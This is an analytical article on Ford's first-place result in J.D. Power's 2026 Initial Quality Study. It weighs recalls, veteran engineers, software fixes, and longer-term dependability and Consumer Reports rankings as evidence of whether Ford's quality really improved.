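Nissan came second among mainstream brands with 156 PP100 and Buick third with 162. Ford was third overall, behind the luxury brands Porsche (138) and Genesis (151). A year earlier Ford had scored 193, which put it tenth among mainstream brands and 14th overall, according to J.D. Power's *Fewer Physical Vehicle Controls and More Problematic Touchscreen Make Infotainment System* (2025). Ford says its 41-point improvement was the largest of any mainstream brand.

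| PP100 (lower is better) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 172 | 193 | 152 |
| Mainstream brands, average | 181 | 187 | 177 |
| All brands, average | 194 | 192 | 175 |

Ford's 2024 score may not be exact, because its source, Ford Authority's *Ford F-150 Highest Ranked Light Duty Pickup In 2025 U.S. Initial Quality* (2025), gets Ford's 2025 score wrong by one point. If the 2024 score is close, about half of Ford's gain in 2026 only reversed its decline in 2025. Ford still improved by 20 points over the two years, far more than the four-point gain of the average mainstream brand.

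In June 2025, Ford (2025) had also said the study showed its quality was continuing to improve, noting that four of its models had come first in their segments, the most of any brand. In 2026, it won only three segments despite a much better score.

The company's article on the 2026 result gives Ford's 2023 rank among mainstream brands as 15th in one passage and 16th in another. DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study for First Time Since 2010* (2026) also gives 16th. Neither rank is strictly comparable with the 2026 rank, because J.D. Power only began counting repair visits in 2024, according to its *Problems Plague BEVs Despite Traditional OEMs Leveling Playing Field with Tesla* (2024).

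A brand can also lose first place quickly. Ram, which makes pickups, had the best score of all brands in 2024, but in 2025 it scored 218 and tied for 24th. J.D. Power warns that its rankings do not necessarily reflect statistically significant differences. Several thousand Ford owners probably took part, so chance is very unlikely to explain Ford's 41-point gain, but it might explain some of the four-point lead over Nissan.

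### Leading both the survey and the recall count

Ford also leads the industry in recalls. Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that recalls can come years after the 90 days the survey covers. For example, the old Focuses and F-150s that Ford recalled again in June 2026 could not have affected a survey of 2026 models.

But Ford recalled some of the vehicles that did well in the survey. The Explorer finished among the top three in its segment less than two weeks before Ford approved the recall over its reclining driver's seat. Ford had received 0.17 reports of that fault per 100 vehicles, so if owners in the survey reported it at the same rate, it added less than a fifth of a point to the Explorer's score.

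The trailer-module recall includes 2026 F-150 and Super Duty pickups, both of which won their segments. Even if every defective module, an estimated 1 percent of the total, had failed within 90 days and every owner had noticed, the fault would have added only one point to either model's score.

The survey therefore mostly measures common annoyances, while a rare but dangerous fault can lead to a recall of every vehicle that might have it. A carmaker can rise a long way in the survey by fixing its menus and cupholders, even if this prevents no recalls.

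### Did the veteran engineers cause the improvement?

Pickup Truck Talk reported that Ford called bringing back veteran engineers the biggest reason for its first place. But Ford's own article lists the engineers among several changes and attributes the largest gain, in infotainment, to better software.

Ford says its infotainment was 11 points better than the industry average. Its total score was 23 points better than average, so infotainment accounts for nearly half of that difference. The veteran engineers, who work in vehicle engineering, may have helped with infotainment, but Ford credits software improvements and describes its new software testing separately.

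Infotainment probably accounts for a smaller share of Ford's improvement since 2025. The industry average for infotainment was 42.6 PP100 in 2025 and rose slightly in 2026, which puts Ford's 2026 score at about 32. Ford has not published its 2025 infotainment score. If it was close to the average, as Ford's total score was, infotainment contributed about ten of the 41 points. The other 31 or so must then come from several categories, since Ford says no other category improved as much.

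The engineers could well have made a difference, and powertrain reliability is a likely area because design reviews can prevent mechanical faults. Ford says powertrain reliability "improved significantly" but gives no number. The daily engine teardowns could also have helped.

Ford made many other changes in these years, including to its management, factory inspections and dealings with suppliers. The Autopian, citing Automotive News, reports that Ford tied bonuses to quality and put suppliers with quality problems on a "no bid" list for future contracts. It also brought parts makers onto the plant floor before production of the 2025 Expedition and Navigator began.

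The timing makes it hard to explain Ford's scores simply by the engineers' work. Ford had been hiring them since about the middle of 2023, yet its score apparently got worse in 2025. Some delay is to be expected because their reviews take place before production, but this also means that earlier teams did the basic design of many 2026 models. For example, Ford launched the current Super Duty, which won its segment in both 2025 and 2026, in early 2023, before the hiring began.

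Another possible cause is that Ford's newer models had time to mature, but this can explain only a small part of the 41-point improvement. The redesigned Expedition, for example, was new in 2025 and finished in the top three of its segment in 2026. In the 2025 study, however, newly launched models averaged 203 PP100 and models carried over from the previous year averaged 190. At those averages, even a brand that went from an entirely new range to an entirely carried-over one would improve by only 13 points. Ford would improve by less than that, because most of its range was not new in 2025.

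Ford could probably find better evidence by comparing the scores with the dates of its changes, since J.D. Power collects responses all year and publishes them monthly for subscribers. If complaints about a screen fell just after a software update, while the hardware stayed the same, the update would explain the drop. If complaints about loose trim fell first for vehicles from the plants that got cameras first, the cameras probably helped.

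The survey shows that Ford's new vehicles improved, but not which of its changes was responsible. Comparing complaints about parts the veterans reviewed with complaints about parts they didn't would help identify the cause, and the same comparison would work for repair costs. Separating defects from design problems, as J.D. Power already does when it ranks factories, would also help.

### What longer-term surveys show

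The Autopian's reviewer found recent Ford test cars surprisingly well built, but wanted to see how they hold up over five years. The 2026 models are too new for any survey to measure that. The closest measure is J.D. Power's Vehicle Dependability Study, which is based on the problems original owners report with three-year-old vehicles.

In J.D. Power's 2026 dependability study, owners of 2023 models reported an average of 204 problems per 100 vehicles, the most since the study was redesigned in 2022. Buick, Mini and Chevrolet were the top three mainstream brands, and no Ford won any of the 12 model awards listed in J.D. Power's announcement, *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026). The Ram 1500 was the most dependable large light-duty pickup, a class the F-150 leads in initial quality, according to SlashGear's *JD Power Has Named Its Most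 Dependable Large Light-Duty Pickup For 2026* (2026).

The previous edition was more encouraging, with Ford rising ten places to 13th for its 2022 models, according to an article by the dealer Westway Ford, *Ford Improved in J.D. Power 2025 U.S. Vehicle Dependability Study* (2025).

Ford designed the 2022 and 2023 models before it hired most of the veterans, so these results are weak evidence about their work. J.D. Power plans to release the next results on 11 February 2027, according to its page *U.S. Vehicle Dependability Study (VDS)*. If it keeps the three-year interval, the study will cover 2024 models in 2027 and 2026 models in 2029.

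Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, offers more recent evidence. In December 2025 it ranked Ford 11th for reliability, the brand's best result in 15 years, and raised the F-150 from below average to average (Consumer Reports, 2025). It asks its members about problems in the past 12 months and gives more weight to serious faults that can lead to expensive repairs. Its predictions for new vehicles generally use data from the last three model years.

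Ford improved again in the ranking of 3 December 2026. It came ninth of 26 brands with a score of 59, five points behind first-placed Honda, according to Wang's *2027年最可靠汽車品牌排行榜出爐* (2026). AutoSpies' *Tesla Hits Its Best Consumer Reports Ranking Ever* (2026) reports that the survey covered about 320,000 vehicles and was the first to put three American brands (Ford, Buick and Tesla) in the top ten.

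The latest ranking is the best independent evidence that Ford's progress goes beyond screens and first impressions. It relies mainly on vehicles from 2024 to 2026, most of which Ford built after it started hiring the veteran engineers, and it gives engine failures more weight than awkward menus.

Lincoln ranked much lower, at 22nd with a score of 36, although it had risen to sixth among luxury brands in J.D. Power's survey. Ford engineers both brands, and models such as the Explorer and Aviator share parts, but whatever improved the Ford brand has not yet done the same for Lincoln.

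Consumer Reports surveys only its own members, who may tend to buy the brands it recommends. That gives it a lot of data on some brands and very little on others, as Kelley Blue Book (2025) points out. Three model years are also too few to reveal faults that develop after long use.

There is disagreement about how well early results predict later ones. When three-year-old vehicles did badly in 2025, J.D. Power (2025) called the result "not unexpected", because owners of the same model year had reported many problems in its 2022 Initial Quality Study. That comparison covers the whole industry, but individual brands can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Toyota scored 200 PP100 in the 2025 Initial Quality Study, worse than Ford, but was Consumer Reports' most reliable brand that December. Ram ranked first for initial quality in 2024 and last in Consumer Reports' 2026 ranking.

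Some of these contradictions arise because the surveys measure different things. A driver who dislikes a Toyota's screen in the first month may still have a car that runs for 15 years. A high rank for initial quality is weak evidence of durability, but initial-quality surveys are useful for finding assembly mistakes, irritating designs and engines that fail early. Pickup Truck Talk describes a new Toyota Tacoma whose engine failed after 200 miles, apparently because of a manufacturing defect.

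### Longer tests of engines and transmissions

Ford responds to doubts about durability by saying it now tests vehicles harder before selling them. Josh Halliburton, its executive director of quality, spoke in 2025 of "tougher testing and rigorous monitoring of new vehicles", as quoted in Town East Ford's *Ford Improved in J.D. Power 2025 U.S. Vehicle Dependability Study*. Ford says its longer powertrain tests are meant to break engines and transmissions so that it can improve them before customers buy them.

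Longer tests should find more of the faults that heat and running time cause, such as the cracked catalytic converters in the Escape and Bronco Sport. If a test reproduced that wear and 18 percent of the converters cracked, as Ford estimated, running only about 15 engines would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crack.

Cracked fuel injectors on the same engine would have been much harder to catch. At the estimated defect rate of 0.3 percent, Ford would have needed to test about 1,000 engines for the same chance of finding one. Running the engines for longer would not by itself have reproduced the years of corrosion that contributed to the cracks.

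The number of engines tested therefore matters as much as the length of the test, but Ford has not said how many it tests. It also has not published a comparison of the faults found in the new tests with those owners later reported, which would show how well the tests reproduce years of driving.
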